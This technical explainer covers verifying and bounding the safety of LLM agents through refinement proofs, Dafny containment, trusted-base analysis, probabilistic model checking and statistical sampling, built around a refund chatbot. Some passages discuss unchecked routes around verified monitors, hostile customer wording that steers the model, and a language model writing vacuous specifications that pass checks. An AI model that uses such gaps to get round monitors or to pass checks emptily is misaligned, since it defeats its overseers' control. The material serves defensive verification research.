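The second row takes the most work. Whenever the program sends a request, "identity checked" and "confirmed" must be true and "payment sent" must be false. Guards can ensure the first two conditions, but the third may fail because some network libraries automatically resend a request if no reply arrives. If the first request succeeded and only the reply got lost, the resent one pays the customer again. The formal model has no permitted step for that second payment, so the proof fails. The shop could fix this by switching off automatic resending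 and handing the conversation to a person if no reply arrives.

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a permission system for agents, addresses the same danger with quotas. Its monitor deducts a permission before it calls the tool and does not restore it if the call fails, so an agent permitted to send one message cannot send a second after an error.

If the two conditions hold, safety properties carry over from the formal model to the program by induction. The starting states form a pair, and each program step leads to another pair, so for every trace of the program, the formal model has a trace with the same payments in the same order. If the formal model never makes a payment before the identity check, the program never does either.

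Refinement requires the match in only one direction, so a program that never leaves the first row of the table would also refine this formal model. Proving that every conversation ends would therefore require an additional argument about the code.

### Containment verification

*Containment Verification*, by Moon and Varshney, applies refinement to PocketFlow, a minimal agent framework, while letting the language model return anything. PocketFlow's core is a loop that runs the current step, reads the label the step returns and follows the transition with that label.

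The language model can influence the verified loop only by returning a value of type Action, which has four variants. The loop turns each action into a boundary event, which represents an effect on the outside world, such as reading a file or calling a tool. If the policy forbids the action, the event has no effect. The policy permits reads only inside a workspace folder, calls only to tools on an approved list, and steps only up to a fixed limit.

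Moon and Varshney wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They represent the language model as a procedure with a return type but no body, so Dafny has to allow for every Action the procedure could return.

Their soundness theorem concerns two formal models that accept the same actions: an abstract one that sets out safe behaviour, and a detailed one that describes how the framework operates. A policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) on the state before a step, the action, the boundary event and the state afterward. The theorem has two assumptions:

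- **Abstract safety.** Every step of the abstract model satisfies its policy, whatever sequence of actions the language model returns.
- **Refinement.** The starting states form a pair, and every step of the detailed model matches an abstract step with the same action and a corresponding event. If the abstract step satisfies its policy, the detailed step satisfies the detailed policy.

It follows that every step of the detailed model satisfies the policy. For any language model and any trace it produces, the starting states form a pair. If the states still form a pair after *i* steps and the language model returns action *a*ᵢ, then by refinement the abstract model has a matching step for *a*ᵢ that leads to another pair. Repeating this builds an abstract trace with the same actions. Every step of that trace satisfies the policy because the abstract model is safe, and refinement implies that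 the matching steps of the detailed trace satisfy it too.

Dafny checked both assumptions for PocketFlow and compiled the verified code to Python. A shim, a small piece of unverified code, passes in the real language model's actions. Moon and Varshney then fed the compiled program a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This is reassuring about the compiler, but the test relied on the program's own record, so it would miss any effect that the program did not record. The guarantee also applies only to this compiled version, not to applications built on the ordinary PocketFlow library.

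The file rule's guarantee depends on the exact wording of the published theorem, which requires every recorded path to start with the workspace folder's path. The path "/work/../payroll" starts with "/work" but leads outside that folder, so a read of the payroll folder would satisfy the theorem unless other code resolves such paths first.

### Writing the specification automatically

Formal models and proofs take a lot of expert labour, so Moon and Varshney built a seven-phase pipeline in which Claude models write them. The main danger is that a language model with access to the code may write an empty specification, one that merely describes what the code already does. To prevent this, the phase that writes the safety rule has access only to the interface and a policy template. Later phases have access to the code but cannot weaken the rule.

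A specification must pass three checks before the final proof attempt:

| Check | What the pipeline does | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Asks Dafny to parse and type-check the files | Success within 30 seconds |
| Vacuity | Strips the proof's central invariant down to almost nothing and empties its lemmas | Dafny rejects the altered proof |
| Discrimination | Has a language model insert a plausible modelling error into the proof file | Dafny rejects the altered proof |

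If a check fails, a repair phase may change the proof but not the main theorem.

The experiment covered two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents, in four runs, with and without the restriction on seeing the code. Every specification passed the three checks, and Dafny completed every proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the dispatch code. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens.

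One of these successes did not show that the agent followed its policy. The document agent was supposed to open only documents on an approved list, but the policy template had fields for tool calls and none for documents. Without access to the code, the language model used the tool-call fields to stand for documents, so the rule still restricted something. With access, it detected the mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty. The rule that every recorded tool call must be on the approved list was then true because there were no recorded tool calls, and all three checks passed even though no rule covered the documents.

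The refund assistant would have the same problem if the identity rule referred to a list called "payments" while the code wrote to one called "refunds". Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each rule applies to something in at least one reachable state. For the shop, that means finding a trace in which "payments" is not empty.

Such a check would still not show that the rule matches what the shop wanted. In the studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, automatic translation from natural language usually produced well-formed logic but often got the meaning wrong, so someone who understands the refund policy has to read the formal rule.

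### Does the guarantee depend on the language model?

Moon and Varshney describe their guarantee as independent of alignment, meaning that it holds whether or not the language model shares its developers' aims. This is correct for the policy that Dafny checked, because the proof covers every action a language model could return. But the guarantee also requires effect exclusivity, which means that every external effect must pass through the verified interface.

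This is hard to establish by listing routes. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) offers no guarantee for any route outside the checked path, and lists files, shell commands, network clients, code repositories and stored memory among the routes to examine. In *Governed MCP*, Son (2026) replaced an earlier claim of complete coverage after a new count found six unchecked routes to system resources.

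Isolation is more dependable than a list because it removes routes nobody thought of. *Kairos* (2026) runs the agent in a virtual machine, an isolated simulated computer, and sends all its network traffic through a proxy, so a script the agent wrote goes through the same monitor as an ordinary tool call. The shop could start by giving the payment key only to the verified controller.

The interface must also be narrow. If one permitted action were "run this shell command", the proof would guarantee little about what the command does. Restricting the type of each argument is not enough. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) shows a real agent framework making an unauthorised payout in a test with a mock payment system. A guard that compared the argument values with a separate policy blocked the same call.

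Truth and honesty remain outside the guarantee, because the policy covers events and not the meaning of replies.

Moon and Varshney argue that a more capable language model can defeat the system only through a mismatch between the specification and the running program, or a gap in the specification. That is true of the theorem, but the model still matters in practice because capable models are good at finding such flaws. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes giving a Claude agent a compression program whose core code had been verified, with the proofs removed. In about 105 million automated test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find a memory overflow in the Lean language's runtime, which the proofs relied on, and a crash in an unverified file parser. Upgrading the shop's language model would leave the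 theorem valid but could make any gap in its assumptions more dangerous.

### The trusted base, item by item

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to apply and that the proof does not itself check. For a refund assistant verified in this way, it would include the following:

| Item | One way it could fail |
|---|---|
| Policy | It allows one payment per conversation, so a customer starts a second conversation and gets the same order refunded again |
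| Relation between program and formal model | It matches issuing store credit with "no step", so the proof ignores credit given without an identity check |
| Single interface | An old promotions script has its own payment key |
| Parser and shim | They accept "NaN" as a refund amount |
| Verifier | A bug makes it accept a false proof of the identity rule |
| Compiler | It leaves out the guard on Refund when it produces the Python code |
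| Runtime, operating system and hardware | A memory error changes "identity checked" from false to true |
| Outside tools and data | The account database returns another customer's passcode |
| One event at a time | Two quick clicks on "yes" start two processes, and both find "payment sent" false |

NaN, short for "not a number", is a special value in ordinary computer arithmetic. Testing whether NaN is greater than any number always returns false, so code that rejects amounts greater than the price paid will let NaN through. A formal model that uses ordinary numbers has no NaN, so a proof about the model doesn't cover this case. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* includes a NaN amount among the cases its guard must reject.

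Shivakumar and colleagues reduce what they must take on trust by running the same Lean functions in the live monitor that they proved correct. They still trust the Python code around those functions and each tool's declared effects. When they registered a batch tool with fewer effects than it had, the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion.

Simultaneous events need a separate proof. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, Khan (2026) proves refinement for three Rust programs that let agents share data, assuming that the lock in Rust's standard library is correct. Khan also reproduced a concurrency fault in ByteDance's deer-flow agent application, in which one update silently overwrote another.

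The best evidence on which items fail in practice comes from older verified software. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months examining three such systems and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layers, three in the verification tools, two in the specifications, and none in the verified protocols. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) similarly places CompCert's bugs in the specification and in trusted, unverified parts, mostly the last stage, which prints assembly instructions.

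One of the specification bugs closely resembles the double refund. It was in IronFleet, a project in which Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues combined refinement with verification of the code itself. Moon and Varshney follow IronFleet's method. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off IronFleet's protection against duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification because the specification did not require that protection. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew of the omission.

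Bugs in the verifier are rarer, but they undermine every proof that uses it. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug in its kernel, the part that checks proofs, that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, even a false one (Lean, 2026).

Most of these weak points are small enough to test directly. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that focuses on the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it detects 13 of their 16 bugs. The shop could similarly feed the parser strange amounts, drop and duplicate replies from the payment service, and delete the guard on Refund to confirm that the proof then fails.

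## How is the probability of a bad outcome calculated?

The refund assistant never pays before the identity check, whatever the language model returns, because ordinary code does the checking. The same argument cannot prove that the assistant never pays a wrong refund. The language model reads the order number from the customer's message and may pick the wrong one of two real orders. That order still belongs to the account, and the amount is still no more than the customer paid. A search under the arbitrary-output assumption immediately finds this violation, which could occur in real use.

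Probabilistic model checking assigns a probability to each transition between states and calculates the chance of ever reaching a bad state.

### A Markov chain for refunds

A Markov chain has a finite set of states, an initial state, a probability *P*(*s*, *s*′) of moving from each state *s* to each state *s*′, and a label on each state that lists the propositions true there. The probabilities of the moves out of a state add up to 1. They depend only on the current state, so they are the same on a customer's third attempt at Collect as on the first.

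Suppose the shop has measured the following probabilities. To keep the arithmetic short, the chain starts at Collect and leaves out handoffs and the retry counter.

| From | To | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Confirm | 0.90 | The language model extracts the right order and amount |
| Collect | Collect | 0.08 | Something is missing or wrong, and the customer tries again |
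| Collect | Error | 0.02 | The language model extracts the wrong order or amount, and nobody stops the refund |
| Confirm | Correct end | 0.95 | The customer agrees and gets the right refund |
| Confirm | Collect | 0.04 | The customer wants to change something |
| Confirm | Error | 0.01 | The language model reads a refusal as a yes |

The reachability probability of Error is the chance that a conversation ever gets there. Write *c* for this probability from Collect and *f* for the same probability from Confirm. Its value is 1 in Error itself and 0 in Correct end, because the conversation never leaves either. Everywhere else, it is the average of the values at the possible next states, weighted by the probability of each move:

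*c* = 0.90 *f* + 0.08 *c* + 0.02

*f* = 0.04 *c* + 0.01

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.92 *c* = 0.036 *c* + 0.029, so *c* = 0.029 / 0.884 ≈ 0.0328. About 3.3% of conversations that reach Collect end in a wrong refund, compared with about 1.1% of those that reach Confirm.

Adding up the conversation's possible loops gives the same answer as the two equations. A single pass through Collect and Confirm ends in Error with probability 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.029 and returns to Collect with probability 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.04 = 0.116. The conversation can make any number of passes, so the total probability of ending in Error is 0.029 × (1 + 0.116 + 0.116² + …) = 0.029 / 0.884.

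Mistakes in Collect account for 2.3 percentage points of the 3.3% probability of a bad outcome, so the shop would gain more from better extraction than from better reading of yes and no. Using the retry counter to limit the customer to three repeats would lower the total by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, because so few conversations need a fourth.

A larger chain has one equation per state. Two widely used model checkers, PRISM and Storm, can solve these equations. PRISM is also the name of a common language for describing such models. Before solving, a checker has to find the states that cannot reach Error and set their values to 0. Otherwise, a state that only loops back to itself would contribute the equation *x* = *x*, which any number satisfies.

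### Stating a limit in PCTL

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds a probability operator, P, to temporal logic. Inside the brackets of P stands a statement about a trace, such as "eventually *p*" or "*p* until *q*". The operator turns it into a statement about a state, which is true if the traces that start there satisfy it with a probability inside the given limit. The shop might require:

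P≤0.05 [ F error ]

This formula means that the probability of eventually reaching an error is at most 5%. It holds at Collect, where the probability is 3.3%. To get the probability itself, a developer can write P=? [ F "error" ], and PRISM reports the value from the initial state.

Two extensions are useful for conversations. The first is a limit on the number of steps within which the event must happen. For example, P=? [ F≤2 error ] gives the probability of an error within two transitions, which is about 3.1% from Collect. The second is putting one P inside another. The formula P≥1 [ G (confirm → P≤0.02 [ F error ]) ] requires that, whenever the conversation is in Confirm, the probability of an error from then on is at most 2%. The refund assistant meets this requirement because its probability of an error from Confirm is 1.1%.

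Few people have applied this to language model agents. Of the 38 studies Dantas and colleagues reviewed, only one treated safety as a probability, and none used PCTL to check an agent's plans. They suggest rewriting familiar rules as probability bounds, for example requiring that the probability of an agent accessing data without authentication be below 0.01. For the refund assistant, such a bound would be weaker than the existing result, since the search has already proved the identity rule outright. Probabilities are useful for rules that depend on what the language model reads.

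### Customers who choose their words

The 3.3% applies when every customer writes in the usual way. Suppose some wording makes the language model do much worse in Collect, for instance a message that mentions a cheap order and an expensive one and steers the model towards the expensive one. The probability of moving to Confirm then falls to 0.50, while the probability of repeating Collect rises to 0.20 and the probability of an error rises to 0.30.

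The customer chooses the wording, so the shop has no sound basis for assigning it a probability. A Markov decision process can include such a choice without giving it a probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which each state has a set of available actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. A Markov chain is the special case with one action per state. Here Collect has two actions, "ordinary wording" and "hostile wording", and Confirm has one.

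A policy is a rule for picking an action, possibly based on everything that has happened so far. Once a policy fixes every choice, only random events remain and the process becomes a Markov chain again. The highest error probability that any policy can achieve satisfies

*c* = max(0.90 *f* + 0.08 *c* + 0.02, 0.50 *f* + 0.20 *c* + 0.30)

with the equation for *f* unchanged. If the customer always uses hostile wording, 0.78 *c* = 0.305 and *c* ≈ 0.391. At that value the ordinary wording is worth only 0.074, so switching to it can't help the attacker. The worst case is about 39%. Clever variation would not raise it either, since for a maximum of this kind some policy that looks only at the present state is always as good as any other.

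Checkers commonly find the maximum by repetition. They start with 0 for every state except Error, put those values into the right-hand side, and use the results as the next values. For Collect this gives 0.300, 0.365, 0.384 and 0.389, approaching 0.391. Stopping early gives an answer that is too low. Volk and colleagues demonstrate this on a children's board game in which players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The best possible play wins 63% of the time, but Storm returned 58% with a very loose precision setting.

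A security claim needs the maximum probability because an attacker can use the hostile wording in every conversation. If one customer in a hundred uses it, 3.6% of conversations end in a wrong refund. The shop can use that average in its accounts, but it understates the risk from an attacker, who succeeds 39% of the time and can try again. Over five independent conversations, the chance of at least one success is about 92%.

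In PCTL, a limit on P must hold under every policy if the model has open choices, according to PRISM's *The P operator*. The formula P≤0.05 [ F error ], which was true of the Markov chain, is false of the Markov decision process. A developer can also ask for the highest or lowest probability over all policies, written Pmax=? and Pmin=?. A guarantee about a good outcome must use the minimum, because hostile customers can push the share of conversations that end correctly down to 61%.

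The 39% is the maximum over only two of the wordings a person could type. The calculation does not cover a third wording with, say, an error probability of 0.6. The arbitrary-output assumption treats the language model's answers as open choices too, which raises the worst case to 100%. Any figure below 100% depends on a belief about how the language model responds to particular people.

The result may also depend heavily on the exact probabilities. Storm accepts ranges in place of single numbers, and in the board game Volk and colleagues let each face of the die have a probability between 5/36 and 7/36, instead of a fair die's 6/36. The players' best chance of winning fell to 43% with the least favourable probabilities and rose to 80% with the most favourable. A shop that estimates its 0.02 from a sample of conversations should expect some of the same uncertainty in its result.

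### Asking the language model in every state

Someone has to supply the probabilities for the calculation. One approach records what the language model does in each situation, which avoids having to measure its errors. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) starts from a Markov decision process that describes a task, and the language model makes the choices. This reverses the roles in the refund example, where the customer made the open choice.

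The tool begins in the initial state. It prompts the language model with a description of that state and converts the reply into one of the permitted actions. It then adds only the states that action can lead to, and repeats the process for each new one. When no new states appear, every state reached has an assigned action, and the result is a Markov chain. The model checker Storm then calculates the exact probability that the chain reaches a bad state. The tool uses only the language model's replies, so the method does not depend on the neural network's size or design.

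The team tested five language models, all small enough to run on an ordinary computer, on three small tasks. In the first, a taxi must not run out of fuel. In the second, a player must cross a frozen lake of 16 squares without falling into a hole, on ice so slippery that a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. In the third, a trader must increase their capital without losing everything. The team compared the models with programs trained on each task by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error.

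| Decision-maker | Taxi runs out of fuel | Player falls in | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's probability of falling into the water on the lake was zero because it visited only four states, all near the start. The goal is at least six moves from the start, so Mistral can never have reached it. A shop's assistant that never pays refunds would likewise have zero probability of paying a wrong one, so the shop should also calculate the probability of a correct refund.

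These models are weak by current standards, but Gross and colleagues meant the experiment to show that the method works, and it does. Almost all of the running time goes to calling the language model. DeepSeek-R1, which generates long reasoning before its answer, took more than four hours for the lake's 17 states, while Llama took 13 seconds.

The tool can fully describe a chatbot's behaviour only if the same prompt always produces the same answer. It queries the language model once per state and records one action, so if the model might act differently next time, the Markov chain describes only one of its possible behaviours. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds to make the answers repeatable. They would have preferred to record the probability of each answer, but Ollama, the program they used to run the language models, did not provide it. On a hosted service, a fixed seed may not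 be enough to guarantee the same answer each time.

The second condition is that the language model must have no memory, so each prompt must describe only the present state. If the controller includes the earlier conversation, the prompt differs for every possible history, and the single state Collect splits into a vast number of states. The prompt also includes the customer's message, and there are too many possible messages to list. The method therefore suits a language model that picks the next step based on a short list of recorded facts better than one that interprets free text.

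### Bounding the probability of one output

The refund assistant's language model interprets free text, and the probability that it gives a particular response to a single message can be calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the response's tokens. The probability that the model obeys a constraint is the sum of the probabilities of all complete responses that obey it. This sum is difficult to compute because there are so many possible responses. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are quadrillions of possible three-token responses.

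*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by adding up the probabilities of the most likely responses first and tracking how much probability remains. The method gives two numbers, called sound bounds, and the true probability is certain to lie between them, whereas a confidence interval has a small chance of missing the true value.

The algorithm keeps a list of unresolved responses, each with its probability. At first the list holds only the empty response, with probability 1, and the bounds are 0 and 1. It then repeats the following:

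1. Take the most probable item on the list.
2. If the response is unfinished, run the language model once to get the probabilities of the next token, and replace the item with all of its continuations.
3. If the response is finished, check it against the constraint. If it obeys, add its probability to the lower bound. If it doesn't, subtract its probability from the upper bound.
4. Stop when every remaining item has a probability no greater than a chosen tolerance.

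In the paper's toy example, a user asks for a command that lists all the files in a folder. The constraint forbids any command that deletes files (`rm`), changes permissions (`chmod`) or touches the password file. The first run of the language model gives `ls` a probability of 0.60 and `echo` 0.15, while the forbidden `rm` and `chmod` get 0.12 and 0.05. The other 0.08 is split between `cat` and an empty answer. With the tolerance at 0.08, the algorithm gets as far as checking four finished commands:

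| Finished command | Probability | Obeys the constraint? | Bounds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ls -la` | 0.30 | Yes | 0.30 to 1.00 |
| `ls` | 0.18 | Yes | 0.48 to 1.00 |
| `echo ~` | 0.10 | Yes | 0.58 to 1.00 |
| `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | No | 0.58 to 0.91 |

This took eight runs of the language model. The probability of a safe command is between 58% and 91%, and the gap of 33 percentage points is the combined probability of everything still on the list. Suresh and colleagues prove that no method that explores the responses one token at a time can reach the same tolerance in fewer runs.

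The constraint here is a safety property, so once a command contains `rm`, no continuation can make it satisfy the constraint. The algorithm can therefore reject `rm` and `chmod` as soon as they appear, which saves three runs and lowers the upper bound to 0.83.

The researchers tested five language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three kinds of hostile prompt, 300 of each. They called a prompt risky if the upper bound proved that the language model would break the constraint more than 10% of the time, and safe if the lower bound proved that it would not break it that often. They left the rest unclassified.

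BEAVER did best on short answers. For prompts designed to extract real email addresses from the Enron archive, it needed 15 to 26 runs of the language model per prompt, and the average gap between its bounds was at most 0.043. It classified 145 to 162 of the 300 prompts as risky, depending on the language model. Drawing random responses and adding up the probabilities of the distinct ones gave almost the same verdicts, but took about 13 times as many runs because the same few addresses kept coming up.

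Longer and more varied answers make the probability harder to bound. On prompts that invited insecure program code, with answers limited to 32 tokens, 143 of the 300 prompts remained undecided for Qwen3-4B, and across the five language models a prompt took more than 1,100 runs on average. Refusals can also keep the bounds wide, even when nearly all of them are harmless, because a language model can decline in so many phrasings that the probability of each one falls below the tolerance. Making the tolerance ten times smaller requires five to seven times as many runs.

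Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the language model's internal activity to guess which branches lead to harmful text and search those first. This gives a sound lower bound on the probability of harm, which can prove a prompt risky but never safe. Suresh and colleagues rebuilt this method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts of two kinds, using two language models. BEAVER proved more prompts risky in every test, for example 47 against 20 in one toxicity test. The comparison counted only prompts with more than a 10% chance of harm, whereas Nazeri and colleagues designed their search to work even when the chance is extremely small.

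BEAVER looks well suited to the Confirm state, where the answer is "yes", "no" or "unclear". A few runs of the language model would give very tight bounds on the probability that it reads "yes, but not that one" as a yes. There are some catches:

- The bounds apply to one exact prompt. The 0.01 in the Markov chain is an average over all the replies that customers send, so the shop would still need a sample of those.
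- The shop needs the probabilities of all the likely next tokens. All five language models in the tests have freely available weights.
- The bounds apply to particular sampling settings. A different temperature changes every probability in the sum.
- The probabilities themselves can vary slightly between runs on the same server, which Suresh and colleagues give as one reason why two of their own experiments disagreed on a prompt or two.

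When a language model reasons before it answers, the reasoning is far too long to explore in this way. Suresh and colleagues instead drew 50 samples of the reasoning for each prompt and bounded the probability of a bad outcome only for the answer that followed. With one such language model, nine of ten programming prompts were risky after some samples and safe after others. The overall figure is therefore a statistical estimate, even though the bound for each answer is certain.

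### Following only the likeliest tokens

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) models text generation as a Markov chain. Each state is a piece of text, and each transition adds a token. A scoring function labels every state, for instance with how positive the text is or how closely it matches a protected work, so that a PCTL formula can refer to the score. Their program, LLMCHECKER, builds the chain and passes it to the model checker Storm.

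To keep the chain small, LLMCHECKER follows only the most likely tokens at each step. It adds them in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a threshold or their number reaches a limit. All other tokens go into a single end state, which receives the remaining probability. This discards relatively little, since the three most likely tokens cover more than 90% of the probability on average for Google's Gemma models.

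One test gave two Gemma models the opening words of *Lolita* and calculated the probability that the next five tokens would closely match the novel. It was 6% for the 2-billion-parameter model and 33% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Another test checked for gendered words after "The player won because". Mistral-7B had a 3.65% probability of producing text that leaned male and a 0.30% probability of producing text that leaned female. The chain for this second test covered only five tokens of text, but it had about 255,000 states and took more than six hours to build.

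Gross and colleagues describe these results as exact, but they are exact only for the text that LLMCHECKER explored. At each step, the Mistral test kept the most likely tokens until their combined probability reached 80% or there were 15 of them. After five steps, the explored text may hold as little as 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the total probability, and less if any step reached 15 tokens before 80%. Some of the unexplored text presumably leans male too, so 3.65% is a lower bound. BEAVER also drops unlikely tokens, but it adds their probability to the upper bound, so its bounds include the uncertainty.

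Omitting unlikely answers matters most for rare errors, which are the ones the shop cares about. Suppose a customer refuses a refund and the language model returns "no" with probability 0.97, "unclear" with 0.02 and "yes" with 0.01. With a threshold of 90%, LLMCHECKER would keep only "no" and report that the probability of a wrong refund is zero.

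## How many conversations must be sampled to trust the calculation?

The 3.3% chance of a wrong refund is only as reliable as the six probabilities in the refund chain, which the shop must estimate from a limited number of conversations. It can estimate the probability of each transition and solve the equations, or it can ignore the chain, run whole conversations and count how many end in a wrong refund. Counting assumes less and often takes fewer conversations. Estimating transitions is more useful if a wrong refund requires several unlikely steps, or if the shop wants to predict the effect of a change before making it.

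### Counting whole conversations

Statistical model checking estimates how likely a property is to hold by running a system many times. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) presents it as an alternative to calculating the probability numerically, which is the method used in the refund equations.

The system can be a black box. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool called MultiVeStA, which needs only three operations from a program: reset, take one step, and report a value. The paper's program simulates residents on a grid of 400 squares who move if too few of their neighbours resemble them. When a language model judged the neighbours for one resident, the overall results did not change, but the simulation ran much more slowly.

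For the refund assistant, a reset would start a conversation with a new simulated customer whose real wishes the shop knows. A step would exchange one message, and the value would record whether the shop had paid a wrong refund. The controller can have any number of states, and the conversation's history can affect the language model in any way. The statistics require only that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution. An assistant that remembers earlier customers would make the runs dependent, and a model update during the test would change the distribution.

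### After 3,000 conversations with no failures

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent conversations all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a test of 3,000 conversations finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would find at least one failure.

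A rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 wrong refunds in a million conversations, and the clean test can't rule that out. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the shop would need about 3 million conversations without a failure. At 1,000 refund conversations a day, that would take more than eight years.

An assistant that meets the limit can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 conversations without a failure. If the shop instead plans 4,750 conversations, it can accept one failure and still show that the rate is below 0.1%, which raises the same assistant's chance of passing to 31%.

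Repeated test scripts make the sample look larger than it is. Suppose the shop picks 100 customer scripts at random and runs each one 30 times, and the assistant always responds the same way to a given script. The shop then has 3,000 logs but only 100 independent results, so a clean test gives an upper bound of about 3%.

### Clopper-Pearson and Hoeffding

The Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934, works for any number of failures. Suppose a test finds *k* failures in *n* conversations, and the shop accepts a probability δ that the interval misses the true failure rate (0.05 for 95% confidence).

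- The lower end is the rate at which *k* or more failures would have probability δ/2. If there were no failures, it is 0.
- The upper end is the rate at which *k* or fewer failures would have probability δ/2.

Three failures in 3,000 conversations give a 95% confidence interval from 0.02% to 0.29%, or roughly 200 to 2,900 wrong refunds per million conversations. The 95% means that if the shop repeated the whole test many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

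A shop that cares only about the upper end can spend the whole 5% there. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses this one-sided version to limit how often a filter misses an attack:

upper bound = Beta⁻¹(1 − δ; *k* + 1, *n* − *k*)

Beta⁻¹ is the quantile function of the beta distribution, which most statistics software includes. With no failures, the formula gives the same 0.1% as before.

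Hoeffding's bound is simpler. If ε is the largest acceptable error in the estimated rate, the number of conversations must satisfy

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Hoeffding's inequality requires ln(40) / 0.0002, or 18,445 conversations, to estimate the failure rate with an error of at most 0.01 at 95% confidence. This number doesn't depend on the failure rate, so it is larger than necessary when failures are rare. For the same precision, Clopper-Pearson needs about 9,700 conversations in the worst case, when half of them fail, and only about 1,300 if the failure rate is near 3.3%. After 3,000 conversations without a failure, Hoeffding's upper bound is 2.5%, while the upper end of the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.12%.

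*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval and warns that many existing tools use methods that are wrong more often than their stated error rate. One such method is the textbook formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If a test finds no failures, the standard error is zero and the formula gives an interval from 0 to 0. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, this would happen in 37% of tests of 1,000 conversations.

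The Clopper-Pearson interval also has a weakness when failures are rare. Nazeri and colleagues point out that its lower bound stays at zero until a failure appears, so a sample with no failures cannot show that a harmful answer is possible. This is one reason they search for harmful answers instead of waiting for one to appear.

### Choosing the number in advance

These guarantees assume that the shop fixes the number of conversations before the test. Stopping as soon as the interval looks narrow enough breaks them, because the width of the interval depends on the failures seen so far. A lucky start makes both the estimate too low and the interval too narrow. Budde and colleagues describe a safe two-stage compromise. The tester uses part of the 5% to make a rough estimate of the rate, calculates from it how many more runs are necessary, and then completes them all.

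Repeating a test until it passes is a cruder version of the same mistake. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 test conversations without a failure. If the test is run 14 times, the chance of at least one run without failures is just over half. A developer who keeps rewording the prompt and testing again runs the same risk, even if none of the new prompts is better. *Risk-certified prompt optimization* uses separate examples for writing the prompts, for certifying and choosing among them, and for the final evaluation.

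### Estimating each transition

*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) describes the usual way to estimate a whole chain, which is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error evenly among the transitions and calculate an interval for each. The chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances, so it stays within 5%. Each of the refund chain's six transitions gets 0.83%. Hoeffding's bound then requires 27,404 visits each to Collect and Confirm to estimate every transition probability to within 0.01. That takes about 27,000 conversations, compared with 18,445 for counting wrong refunds to the same precision.

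The final answer can also be less precise than the estimates used to calculate it. A Markov chain with interval probabilities has a range for each transition instead of a single number. The probabilities can take any values within their ranges, as long as those out of each state add up to 1.

Suppose the error probability may be as high as 0.03 at Collect instead of 0.02, and as high as 0.02 at Confirm instead of 0.01. The additional probability comes from the successful exits, so the move from Collect to Confirm falls to 0.89 and the move from Confirm to Correct end falls to 0.94. The equations become

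*c* = 0.89 *f* + 0.08 *c* + 0.03

*f* = 0.04 *c* + 0.02

This gives *c* = 0.0478 / 0.8844, so the chance of a wrong refund rises from 3.3% to about 5.4%. If both error probabilities are instead 0.01 lower than the original estimates, the chance falls to 1.1%. An uncertainty of one percentage point either way in each error probability therefore changes the result by more than four points across the range.

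In a larger chain, the checker finds the highest value by the same repeated calculation as before. At each state, it also moves as much probability as the ranges allow to the next states from which an error is currently most likely.

Roughly 1,000 conversations would justify the limits of 0.03 and 0.02 with 95% confidence overall, if the shop treats the probabilities of a repeat as known. About 33 of them would end in a wrong refund, and the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound for that count is about 4.4%. The chain's bound is looser because it is calculated with both error rates at their limits at once, which is unlikely. *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (2016), an empirical comparison, likewise suggested that learning a model first may be less effective than statistical model checking given the same amount of time.

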